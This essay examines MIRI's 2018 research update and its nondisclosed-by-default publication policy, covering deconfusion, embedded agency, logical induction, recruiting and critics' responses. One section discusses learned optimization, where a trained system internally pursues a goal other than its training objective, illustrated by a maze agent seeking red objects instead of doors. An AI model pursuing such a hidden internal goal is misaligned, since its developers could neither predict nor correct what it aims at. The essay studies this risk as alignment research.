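# MIRI's 2018 research update and its nondisclosed-by-default policy

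## The research MIRI announced in 2018 and the idea of deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2018 it worked mainly on the theory of how to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. On 22 November 2018 it published Nate Soares's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a long post about a line of research that its staff had started the year before. Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained the purpose of the research, asked software engineers to come and work on it, and announced that MIRI would now keep most results internal unless someone decided to release them. Two years later, according to *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*, he judged that the new directions had "largely failed".

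Several MIRI staff wrote the post. Soares wrote a good part of it, supplied many of the ideas and endorsed all of it, so it is fair to attribute its views to him.

### From the Singularity Institute to Agent Foundations

According to MIRI's own account of its history, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to hasten smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years Yudkowsky realized that somebody would have to align such an AI with human values, and the institute turned to that problem. Open Philanthropy, one of its funders, says that for several years the work was mostly public writing, attempts to influence intellectuals, and a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 the institute took its present name and moved to technical research.

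MIRI published its first research agenda a year later. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They thought engineers would need some theory before they could trust such a system, and they compared the problem to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, could not be a mere machine, because no move in chess necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to search the tree of possible moves and backtrack. Nobody can build the full tree, but Soares and Fallenstein say that without the idea of it, it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program. They wanted to develop the same kind of theory for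 general intelligence.

By 2018 MIRI's researchers had come to see most of this agenda as a single problem, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents through two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, seeing it through a screen and acting on it through a controller, and he can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and has to reason about herself as part of it. The standard theories of rational choice work for Alexei but fail for Emmy, sometimes even on very easy problems.

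Suppose an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. A common recipe is to work out the probability of each outcome B given each action A, and pick the action with the best prospects. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, then the probability of A = "take the $5" is zero, and the recipe returns

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(B \wedge A)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

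The agent cannot compare its choice with the alternative, because the alternative has no defined value. An agent that searches for proofs about its own behaviour can do worse by taking the $5. It may prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", which is true only because the agent never takes the $10. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem to show that such an agent will find this kind of proof if it searches long enough.

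Soares's favourite example of progress on this agenda is logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. *Logical Induction* (2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents on a given day means a probability of 50% on that day. The method requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit these prices. Roughly, this means that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, 2017). Soares readily granted that machine learning researchers had no use for this, but he was pleased because a few years earlier he and his colleagues could not have written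 down any theory of the problem.

*2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that MIRI's senior staff now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, somewhat sooner than before. They cited the money and talent flowing into the field, the leading laboratories' open pursuit of AGI, and AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human Go players without any large conceptual advance. The change was modest, and MIRI's pooled estimate still assigned a medium-to-high probability to scenarios with no AGI by 2035. But MIRI decided to explore some new and very preliminary research directions, and to keep that work private until at least late 2017. Work on Agent Foundations continued, with mixed results by MIRI's own ratings. On the five-point scale in *2018 research plans and predictions*, MIRI gave its public work on how an agent can model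 the world that contains it a 5 for both 2015 and 2016 and a 2 for 2017.

### What deconfusion means

Soares thought MIRI's strategy made little sense to anyone who lacked an idea he called deconfusion. He used the term to mean getting to the point where one can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares's example is infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in the same way. By twenty he no longer was, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians, above all Georg Cantor, had worked out. Cantor called two collections equally large if their members can be paired off. If eight new items are put at the front of the endless list 1, 2, 3, … and everything else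 moves down eight places, the new list still pairs off with the old one. That is all "8 plus infinity is infinity" has to mean. Taking an endless collection away from an endless collection can leave nothing, eight things, or endlessly many, so the subtraction that produced 8 = 0 was invalid. Soares was no better a mathematician than Cantor or the leading minds of 1700, but he had inherited the concepts. The property he cares about most is that once somebody has become less confused, other people can easily pick up the result. He sees the same pattern in physics, where James Clerk Maxwell turned Michael Faraday's notebooks into a few equations.

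The confusion about infinity has been resolved, but Soares also gave an example that still confused him when he wrote. Deep Blue and AlphaGo reason only about a chess or Go board, he observed, which is one reason nobody need fear that they will take over the world, however much computing power they get. Some alignment problems seem to begin only when a system is "reasoning about the real world", but it is unclear what that means. It can't require that the system consider the true universe among its possibilities, since ancient humans reasoned about the real world without any notion that physical equations describe the universe. Perhaps the system must contain a small representation of the whole of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts and a chessboard doesn't. Soares had no answer, and suspected that the questions themselves were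 confused.

Researchers have since made some headway. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that one can test. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, and the candidate world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains that model if

$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha,$$

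where $\varphi$ takes the real room to its floor plan, $\alpha$ is the camera that turns the room into input, $f_1$ is the first part of the network's computation, and $g$ is a simple readout, for instance a linear one, from the network's internal activity. In words: reading the floor plan off the inside of the network gives the same answer as drawing it from the room. For the network to have *learned* the model, an equally simple readout must fail on the raw camera input. Otherwise the floor plan was in the data all along.

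This definition deconfuses "representation" but not "the whole of reality". It allows the world to be anything on which one can define a function, and Li and colleagues apply it to modular arithmetic as well as to living rooms, so a Go program could satisfy it. The survey *World Models* (2026) requires only that a world model represent enough for useful prediction and control, a requirement that both the hunter-gatherer and AlphaGo meet. Neither definition captures the distinction Soares makes between them.

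A more general weakness of his account is that people can easily mistake feeling less confused for being less confused, and Soares offers no test that an outsider could apply. He admits that, for the time being, the case that MIRI's work produced deconfusion had to rest mostly on abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. Useful applications can also come before clarity. Soares lists Augustin-Louis Cauchy's nineteenth-century overhaul of analysis as an example of deconfusion, but mathematicians had by then been using calculus to great effect for more than a century. Soares and Fallenstein had addressed this objection in 2014. They agreed that applications often precede theory and claimed only that certain insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people.

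### Why MIRI thought alignment needed it

The main argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence with no model of the process, merely by keeping the genes that spread. Human brains pursue things that used to go along with spreading genes, and humans now eat ice cream, play video games and use birth control. Soares feared that AI developers could reach AGI in the same blind way, by training a large system to score well on some measure, and find afterwards that the system was internally aiming at something else. He thought developers would need a coherent concept of "aiming" to avoid this mistake.

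Seven months after the post, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), written with MIRI's support, stated the worry more precisely. It distinguishes what a system is *optimized to do* from what it *optimizes for*. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for an object that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. A neural network might be like the cap, or it might run its own search, ranking possible plans by an internal objective that need not match the one used in training. In one of the paper's examples, a program learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn identical scores in those mazes, so in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the program may navigate skillfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

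Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the evolution story to survive intense scrutiny, and offer it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. That seems about right. Humans show that blind optimization for one thing can produce a mind that wants other things, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens, or whether it would happen to a network that engineers train, inspect and retrain. The paper describes the conditions that lead to such networks as very poorly understood. An opponent can take that as a reason not to be alarmed yet, but this poor understanding was exactly what Soares was complaining about.

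It also explains why MIRI avoided a kind of safety research that others were pursuing, which tries to make existing systems more robust so that they fail less often on unusual inputs. Researchers can measure progress in this work, and Soares did not call it worthless, but he thought even large gains would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align. A robust system does the same thing in more situations, but if its developers can't say what it is aiming at, they learn little about what it will do once it is much more capable than they are.

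### An objection about the word "optimization"

The post soon drew comments on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, under Bensinger's link post *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). John Maxwell liked the goal of deconfusion but thought MIRI was creating some of its own confusion. In machine learning, he pointed out, "optimization" nearly always means finding the maximum or minimum of a mathematical function. MIRI uses the word for that, and also for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two problems had little in common, since they don't have the same form and people solve them with different algorithms. He was responding to Soares's remark that training a system "to optimize for X" may not yield a system that internally optimizes for X.

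Maxwell was right that there are two concepts. Abram Demski of MIRI reached much the same view in *Selection vs Control*, which he wrote in response to the work on learned optimization. In Demski's terms, a search algorithm does selection. It tries options and scores each one, and only the final pick matters. A heat-seeking missile does control. It flies a single path on which every adjustment counts, and it gets no information about how other paths would have gone. Demski thought people made real errors by confusing the two. *Embedded Agency* has a similar admission that, for an agent like Emmy, nobody can yet say what optimization is "without making major type errors".

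Maxwell had found a fault in the vocabulary that was useful to fix, but separating the concepts doesn't solve Soares's problem. Training selects among possible networks. The selected network may then act in the world as a controller, and it may run its own internal search to decide what to do, as chess programs do. Having separate names for the two kinds of optimization makes it easier to ask whether selecting for X produces a controller that pursues X. Demski wrote several thousand words on the subject and reported that he was probably still somewhat confused.

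### The three themes, and what Soares left out

The new directions grew out of separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier. Soares described the new directions under three headings.

Soares began with the search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", as an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. A computer works out which small change to each of the network's adjustable numbers would reduce the error, makes all those changes, and repeats the process many times. The method works on a very wide range of problems, but it produces a mass of numbers that nobody designed and few people can interpret. MIRI wanted something as widely applicable that would be transparent and easier to align from the start. It was not trying to beat existing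 methods on speed or efficiency, and Soares warned that its algorithms would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon.

The second theme was to find parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition". Early AI programs were transparent in a sense, since programmers wrote their symbols and rules by hand, but Soares ruled out a return to that style. He also wanted to stay connected to processing below the level of explicit symbols, as in neural networks. The third theme was to run experiments on alignment problems "deeper" than any that researchers had yet put into a computational environment.

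This work required software, both to test the researchers' intuitions and to let them run the next test quickly. MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language whose programs consist largely of mathematical functions, and its researchers often thought about the code in terms of type theory. A type specifies what kind of thing an expression stands for, and a Haskell compiler rejects a program whose types don't fit together. The appeal is easy to see for people whose subject has "type errors" in its basic concepts. Soares also presented this to recruits as a source of clear feedback, since code either type-checks or doesn't.

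Soares gave few other details. He described no algorithm or experiment, and did not say which alignment problems the third theme covered. The closest he came to an example of the research was a question he used to attract applicants, whether there is "a loophole-free way to upper-bound the amount of optimization" going on inside an optimizer. He mentioned one result, a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem (how an agent can trust a successor that reasons at least as well as it does), which he had stumbled on while working mainly on the new directions. The paper was to appear soon, "or, at least, eventually", but MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) still listed it as forthcoming the following May. Soares conceded that there are many foolish or doomed ways to look for new foundations and said he believed MIRI's had a chance, but readers had no way to check this.

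Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong commenter, asked what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like. A neural network, he wrote, is just a very flexible family of models for gradient descent to work on. He argued that anything that can recognize cats will be complicated, and doubted that a different family of models would change that. The best he could suggest was to organize the complexity by building the model from reusable pieces about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them. But he also saw evidence against this in residual networks, a successful design for image recognition, which he thought work well because they are built without the pretence that each neuron is a meaningful unit on a human scale.

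This was a better challenge to the first theme than anything in the post. If the complexity comes from the cats, no choice of foundation will remove it, and "transparent" can at most mean that the pieces have labels. MIRI might have had a reply, but nobody gave one in the thread, and Soares's statement of the themes doesn't include one.

### The appeal to engineers

The post was also a recruiting notice. Soares wrote that for years, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to find another mathematician of a rather unusual kind, one whose taste in problems closely matched the existing staff's. He now believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could move the work forward. The new research seemed to "give out its own guideposts", so newcomers could see what to do next with less of that shared taste. MIRI also had more money than before, and thought it was short of time.

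Soares asked for people who think natively in mathematics or code, take confusion about alignment seriously, and program about as well as a top engineer at Google. They didn't need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience, but they would have to move to Berkeley to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting. MIRI's *2018 Fundraiser* (2018), published a few days later, set a goal of adding ten research staff over 2018 and 2019 and planned for spending to rise from $2.1 million in 2017 to about $4.8 million in 2019.

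Engineers could apply or write to Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who handled much of the recruiting. MIRI also recruited through AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a workshop of four and a half days that it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. MIRI paid all expenses and admitted only people Shlegeris thought were probably good enough to hire. It gained one full-time researcher, four interns and around ten people with good prospects of joining within a year from the eight workshops it held in 2018. Skilled programmers who needed time to study first could join a retraining programme, which had $150,000 from Open Philanthropy. *Summer MIRI Updates* (2018) explained that the programme paid for three to six months away from other work.

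Mathematicians interested in Agent Foundations had a separate and slower path to being hired, through online forums, internships and a summer fellowship that had attracted more than 170 applications for 30 places. MIRI usually hired people it already knew for that research.

MIRI added three research staff in 2018. The best known was Edward Kmett, a prolific author of Haskell software. In *MIRI's newest recruit: Edward Kmett!*, MIRI (2018) used the news to appeal to functional programmers again, arguing that the building blocks of AI "just aren't sufficiently transparent". Kmett was to spend part of his time helping the team grow and the rest on his own project, a language and tools for writing very complex programs with known desirable properties. MIRI admired the project but did not count it among its new directions.

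## The nondisclosed-by-default rule and the reasons for it

MIRI was hoping to attract engineers just after deciding to publish much less. Most of what its researchers found would now stay inside MIRI "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". Soares expected that MIRI would usually release a result because someone anticipated a specific safety benefit from doing so. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) described the policy as a decision "to default to nondisclosure on new results".

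### What a default changes

The default matters for results that nobody has assessed, because a careful research group will withhold a result it knows to be dangerous and publish one it knows to be safe and useful, whatever its formal policy. A group that publishes by default releases unassessed results once somebody writes them up, unless somebody objects. MIRI would now withhold them until somebody made a case for releasing them. A theoretical group has many such results because it is very hard, Soares thought, to know what ideas might follow from an insight five or ten years later.

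MIRI had proposed a milder norm in 2017. When it kept its exploratory work private that year, it added in a footnote that research groups should weigh the costs and benefits of publishing anything that could hasten AGI, and should hold it back in doubtful cases unless they had strong reasons to publish. Unlike that norm, the 2018 rule applies even when nobody suspects that a result could hasten AGI.

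MIRI's rule also differs from the more familiar practice of withholding a particular finding, because it applies before anyone has examined the results. On 5 December, the AI developers Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. Because they knew what they had found, they could say that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that the newer "post-quantum" standards did not share them, and that everyone should move to those standards, as both companies planned to do by the middle of 2027. Anthropic had treated other findings differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described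 attacks on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES, neither of which affected any system in use.

Soares warned that he was only trying to convey how he thought about the decision, not to offer an argument that should persuade any rational person in his position. A gap in his reasoning therefore doesn't refute him. But he was asking people to move to Berkeley and work under this policy, so they had good reason to test the arguments for it.

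### The risk of helping to build AGI

The reason most specific to AI was that a successful alignment theory might also help people build more powerful systems. Soares used two pieces of mathematics to show when this would and wouldn't happen.

In interval arithmetic, a program carries a lower and an upper bound through a calculation instead of a single rounded number. A computer that keeps three digits stores the square root of 2 as 1.41 and squares it to get 1.99, with no sign of the error. A program that uses intervals stores [1.41, 1.42], always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, and gets [1.98, 2.02] after squaring, which is certain to contain the right answer. Interval arithmetic is slower than ordinary arithmetic, and its only purpose is to keep track of the error. Someone who discovers it learns something new about arithmetic with no risk of speeding up matrix multiplication,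 which neural networks mostly depend on. If alignment theory turned out like this, Soares wanted MIRI to distribute it as widely as possible.

Soares contrasted this with probability theory, which can't recognize pictures of cats by itself. A programmer can build a network to do so without thinking much about probability. But probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms. If alignment theory turned out to be similar, publishing it might bring AGI closer, and Soares was much less sure that this would do good. Because it seemed so hard to predict what a given insight would lead to, he called for conservatism and "potentially very long delays".

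These premises are plausible and support some caution, but they don't by themselves justify the rule, because the same unpredictability applies to benefits. If nobody can foresee which insight will help someone build AGI, nobody can foresee which one will help an outsider solve an alignment problem. Yet MIRI usually required a specific, anticipated benefit before releasing a result, while the possibility of an unspecified, unanticipated harm was enough to withhold it. One could defend that asymmetry by arguing that the harms are much larger or harder to undo, but Soares supplies only part of that argument.

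Soares gave this worry less weight if AGI was near. If deep learning was already very close to AGI in 2018, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence capabilities research, and most of their value would come from whatever applied directly to deep-learning systems. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares would not adopt a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

That seems reasonable, but it is in some tension with the first reason on his list, that MIRI was in a hurry. Hurrying makes most sense if AGI may come soon. In that case, secrecy prevents little harm and greatly hinders other researchers, who have little time to use whatever MIRI eventually releases. Secrecy is more valuable if AGI is far off, when there is less need to hurry. An organization that is unsure about timelines can have both concerns, but it should discount each by the chance that the other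 timeline is right.

### Walls in researchers' heads

Soares also argued that the prospect of publication was making MIRI's researchers think less well. They knew an alignment idea might lead to a capabilities insight. It took a lot of effort to work out whether it would, and they usually hadn't made that effort, so many of them flinched away from having the idea in the first place. He thought the area they were avoiding might well include most of the deep insights they were looking for. A researcher who is promised privacy can have the idea, tell colleagues about it, and put off judging whether it is dangerous until somebody proposes to publish it.

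His evidence was reports from the researchers, including himself. MIRI had set up closed rooms and retreats where everyone understood that no idea would leave, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. Participants said they could think more freely and their brainstorming went further. Soares doesn't say how many retreats or participants there were, or what came out of them, and he doesn't compare them with equally long retreats where people could share the ideas afterwards. Retreats also take people away from email and meetings, which might help anyone think more freely. Still, the effect is easy to believe. David Manheim, commenting under Bensinger's link post, recognized it from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain threats in case they give somebody the idea.

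This argument, unlike the one about capabilities, works even if the fear is groundless. Some of the worries seemed paranoid or silly to MIRI on reflection, but Soares thought the researchers had still gained by postponing the assessment. He attributed their caution partly to the "conservative security mindset" MIRI tried to encourage in them, however. So MIRI had helped to create the inhibition it now wanted to relieve, and if the fear was groundless, telling people to worry less would have been simpler.

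Free thinking also may not require nondisclosure as the lasting default. People in a closed room need to know that nobody will repeat what they say. MIRI could have promised them that and still reviewed each finished result after a year, with publication as the normal outcome. Perhaps researchers who expect to publish in a year would start censoring themselves immediately, which would explain why the closed rooms had such a discouraging exit procedure. The reports from the retreats can't settle this because they describe only the strictest version.

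### Focus

Soares thought privacy might also help people concentrate, though he called this a minor consideration on its own. Solitary or isolated people have often done early scientific work, and many startup founders say they like working in "stealth mode". He wrote that until people have spent a long time in a closed room, it is hard for them to appreciate how much of their attention goes into imagining what others will think of their research. MIRI also encouraged its researchers to treat exposition as secondary, even in public work.

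Writing for others can also help the research itself, however. MIRI had acknowledged in 2017 that writing up results would often be worth the effort, both for the writing process and for the resulting papers. Soares said in 2018 that writing the logical induction paper had made Garrabrant and his colleagues less confused. MIRI could get some of this benefit from internal write-ups, but internal readers already share most of the writer's assumptions.

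### Faraday's journals and Maxwell's equations

Soares thought outsiders would lose little. He called most of MIRI's current research "a form of rambling", comparable at best to Michael Faraday's journal. Most practical scientists could skip the journal and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to distill it into three equations, and Faraday didn't need to promote it in the meantime. Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why MIRI was doing the research, and he concluded that they weren't getting much out of the papers.

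The history is less favourable to him. Faraday kept a detailed laboratory diary, but he also published a great deal. Al-Khalili (2015), in *The birth of the electric machines*, counts thirty papers between 1832 and 1856 in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, all titled *Experimental Researches in Electricity*. Maxwell learned from these published *Researches*. Longair (2015), in *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’*, quotes Maxwell's recollection that he had resolved to read no mathematics on electricity until he had read them through. Faraday needed someone else to put his theory into mathematical form, and he could not have picked that person in advance, because Maxwell was a baby when Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831.

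Maxwell didn't finish the distillation either. *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* (1865) set out twenty equations in twenty variables. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Longair quotes, credits the next generation (Hertz, Lorentz and Einstein) with clarifying the theory's concepts. They could do so because they had access to Maxwell's work.

Faraday did withhold an idea once. In March 1832, he wrote in *Faraday to John George Children and Sealed Note 12 March 1832* that magnetic action probably takes time to spread, and compared it to vibrations on the surface of disturbed water. He wanted to test this himself and was worried about credit, not danger, so he asked the Royal Society to keep the note unopened in its strong box as proof of the date. The Society opened it in 1937.

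Faraday published a related idea in 1846. Standing in for another lecturer at short notice, he speculated at the end of the evening that light might be a vibration in the lines of force that connect particles. He wrote the idea up in *Thoughts on Ray Vibrations* only because word of it was sure to spread, and he regretted not keeping it much longer "for study, consideration, and, perhaps final rejection". According to Longair, it met with considerable scepticism. But Maxwell cited it in 1865 and called Faraday's theory of light "the same in substance" as his own, except that in 1846 there were no data for calculating the speed of the waves.

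This history partly supports Soares. Most scientists got nothing from the 1846 speculation, and Faraday's thinking had improved in the fourteen years since the sealed note. He now said that the vibrations of light had to be sideways, unlike those he attributed to disturbed water. Maxwell might also have found his theory without the speculation. But Soares's argument depends on early ideas being of little use to the people who eventually finish them, and in his own example that person was an outsider working from published papers. Soares did invite outsiders studying the same confusions to get in touch or consider joining MIRI. That could help an established researcher, but it does little for somebody who would first have discovered the subject by reading about it.

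### Releasing later, and leaving outreach to others

MIRI could release a withheld result later but could not take back a published one. Soares expected MIRI to know more in future about which findings to develop and whom to tell, which might be the general public, only other closed safety groups, or groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good. He also admitted that the longer MIRI waits, the less time others have to build on a result, and the more likely they are to waste effort finding it for themselves. For example, Joseph Henry discovered induction in America a few months before Faraday, as Al-Khalili notes, but Faraday found it independently and published first.

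This is a good argument for waiting if somebody will review the result later, but Soares's post sets no date for a review and assigns nobody to do it. Delay can also be irreversible, because if AGI arrives before MIRI decides whether to release the result, researchers will have permanently lost the years in which they could have used it.

Outreach had once been another reason for MIRI to publish, and Soares still considered it valuable. But he thought that most research worldwide motivated by concern about AGI safety was already aimed at influencing or building the field, and that MIRI's comparative advantage was working directly on the core problems. He also believed that small communities often solve such problems, and that some confusions can't be resolved until others have been. He expected the concepts to spread quickly once they were coherent, as he thought Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*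 had shown for the basic case that AI is risky.

These reasons explain why Soares didn't want to spend his days persuading people, but not why MIRI should keep a finished note from the few outsiders working on the same problem. Sharing it with them would be collaboration and wouldn't require persuading anyone. His point about sequence is, if anything, a reason to share, because an outsider who might be able to take the next step can't do so without knowing about the previous one.

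### Not yet useful, possibly dangerous

Soares wrote that MIRI's current insights weren't of much practical use and that they might be dangerous to publish. Both can be true if the danger comes later, as probability theory was no help with image recognition in 1700 but is useful for it now. But if a capabilities researcher can pick up an idea ten years after it is published, so can an alignment researcher. An idea's lack of practical use today is therefore little evidence of how much the world loses if MIRI doesn't publish it.

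One possible answer is that far more people are trying to make AI powerful than are trying to understand it, so an insight that gets out is more likely to reach the wrong reader. Soares comes close to saying this when he complains that few people share MIRI's concern about its confusions. But he also says that most people in the field look at MIRI "kind of funny" for being excited about things like logical induction. If fewer people pay attention to MIRI's papers, the papers can do less harm and less good. Much of the case for secrecy therefore rests on its effect on MIRI's own staff, for which the evidence was a set of informal reports.

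### Logical induction under the old practice and the new rule

Under its old practice, MIRI already checked results for danger and could publish those that passed. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure its 2016 work on logical induction wasn't dangerous before publishing it, even though the work involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

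Under the new rule, the discoverers could have told their colleagues immediately and left the check for later. That might have spared them some worry, although Soares doesn't say that anyone had held back an idea about logical induction. But the method's harmlessness would no longer have been enough to justify publishing it. Somebody would usually have had to name a specific benefit to safety, and it is hard to see what that would have been. Soares valued the paper mainly as a sign of reduced confusion. His strongest claim for its relevance to AI was that it gave "an interesting hint" about how real systems might reason, since they might also use probabilities in mathematics.

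A generous reviewer might have accepted that, and the word "usually" would have allowed MIRI to publish for some other reason, such as recruitment. A reviewer who followed the normal standard would probably have kept the paper internal. Yet Soares cites logical induction in the post as part of MIRI's record of success at this kind of research, and readers could judge that example for themselves only because MIRI had published it.

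### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five drawbacks and expected them to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, since it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere. It would get less scientific feedback from visitors and outside scholars. Prospective donors would find it harder to tell whether the work was worth supporting. Keeping secrets would also have social downsides and add administrative work.

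Soares planned to work hard at offsetting only part of the first drawback, through the workshops, internships and other routes into MIRI that he advertised in the same post. He wasn't very worried about the loss to researchers elsewhere, because he thought early ideas were of little use to them. Some of those researchers were more worried, and commenters under Bensinger's post mentioned duplicated work and future recruits having less to study. Soares expected MIRI to bear the other three drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it was less short of money and less interested in outreach, and Soares predicted that the policy would, on the whole, significantly speed up its research.

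The loss of feedback looks like the most serious of the five, since researchers can't easily tell for themselves whether they have become less confused. Outside readers can notice when a concept that seems clear to its inventors still doesn't make sense, as John Maxwell did with "optimization" when he read the 2018 post. MIRI would now show such readers much less of its work, and Soares described no substitute for them.

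## How researchers, donors and the press responded

Axios covered the policy within a week, in a short news report of 28 November 2018 titled *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*. It called MIRI "the first to stop openly publishing all of its findings". This wording and the headline wrongly suggest that MIRI would publish nothing. MIRI had said that most results would stay internal, as Axios quoted further down, and the paper on learned optimization that it supported came out the following June.

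MIRI had withheld material before the 2018 policy. Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer of AI safety charities, knew of something MIRI had decided not to publish in 2010 and, as far as Larks knew, had never released. Larks thought MIRI might have forgotten it. A withheld result is easily forgotten if nobody has the job of reviewing it.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's policy was useful, "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. OpenAI's charter said that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and Clark said the company was at an early stage of acting on this. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 but published the methods for building it, whereas MIRI was withholding the ideas themselves.

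As an experiment, though, MIRI's policy had a serious flaw. Soares predicted that it would speed up MIRI's research, but only MIRI could tell whether that happened. Outsiders could count its papers and hires, so most of the data Clark hoped for would be about the policy's drawbacks.

### Researchers outside MIRI

Much of the early discussion took place under Bensinger's link post on LessWrong, where nobody from MIRI replied. Ben Pace, who quoted long passages of Soares's post for discussion, thought secrecy by default was "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field of alignment research, but that it made sense for an organization that planned to focus entirely on research for the next few years.

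In another comment, which cites an essay Sam Altman published in 2019, Pace called the policy "quite sensible" because it might improve focus. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked alone from 1945 to 1948 and learned to trust his own judgement over the consensus. This example supports solitude better than secrecy, since nothing about Grothendieck's work required him to hide his answer from anyone. His teachers had told him not to worry about what "volume" really meant. He worked out an answer anyway, but Henri Lebesgue had published it more than forty years earlier. Finding it again may have been an excellent education, but a field in a hurry would lose time if its researchers made a habit of this.

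David Manheim, who recognized MIRI's problem from biosecurity, attributed the cost to keeping what people think about separate from what they discuss. Under MIRI's rule, colleagues can talk freely with each other but must still keep that separation with outsiders, which makes those conversations harder. Pace described such conversations in December 2019, writing about secrecy in general. He now regularly spent the first five to twenty-five minutes agreeing on what he could repeat, and he often turned down information that came with strict conditions. He had seen a researcher he respected try to discuss secrecy itself with a friend and realize after ten minutes that secrecy ruled out explaining the reasons.

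Donald Hobson was concerned about how the policy would affect future researchers. He thought AGI was far enough away that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs had not yet entered the field. Someone who might join MIRI in five years, he argued, learns the subject and finds out whether they have the ability by reading MIRI's work. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would work through them.

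Pace's experience is a reason to doubt the value of the rough notes. He wrote in 2019 that MIRI's papers had mostly confused him and that he had wasted most of the time he spent on them. He first understood what guided the research when he read *Embedded Agency*. If other readers are like him, a good explanation would help them more than early access. But somebody has to decide to publish the explanation, and *Embedded Agency* had begun to appear shortly before MIRI announced the new rule.

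Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, was planning a dissertation on limiting an agent's impact and how hard it optimizes. He said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, though he understood MIRI's reasons for the policy and thought it might be beneficial. His concern was reasonable because the research question Soares used to attract applicants, about putting an upper bound on the optimization inside an optimizer, was close to his own topic. In 2019 Turner and his colleagues published a way to discourage an agent from doing irreversible damage. It makes the agent consider a set of randomly generated goals, at least one of which the damage would probably make harder to achieve. Nobody outside MIRI could say whether it had already developed a similar method.

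John Maxwell, the commenter who had objected to MIRI's use of "optimization", argued for having several independent AI safety teams because they are unlikely to all miss the same fatal flaw. He quoted an account of NASA giving three teams the same specification, then running all three programs and settling any disagreement by majority vote. This partly supports secrecy, since teams that read each other's drafts may pick up each other's mistakes. But NASA's method works because the final system can compare the output of all three programs, so a team that never shares its work can't help catch the others' mistakes.

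A commenter called rk asked whether someone undecided between MIRI's view and that of Paul Christiano, an OpenAI researcher, could support both disclosure policies. MIRI's policy might suit a world in which AGI needs fundamental new insights, and Christiano's a world in which existing methods are enough. Nobody answered, but the two policies seem compatible. Soares worried about what a particular kind of insight might make possible, so a group doing a different kind of research has little reason for secrecy on those grounds.
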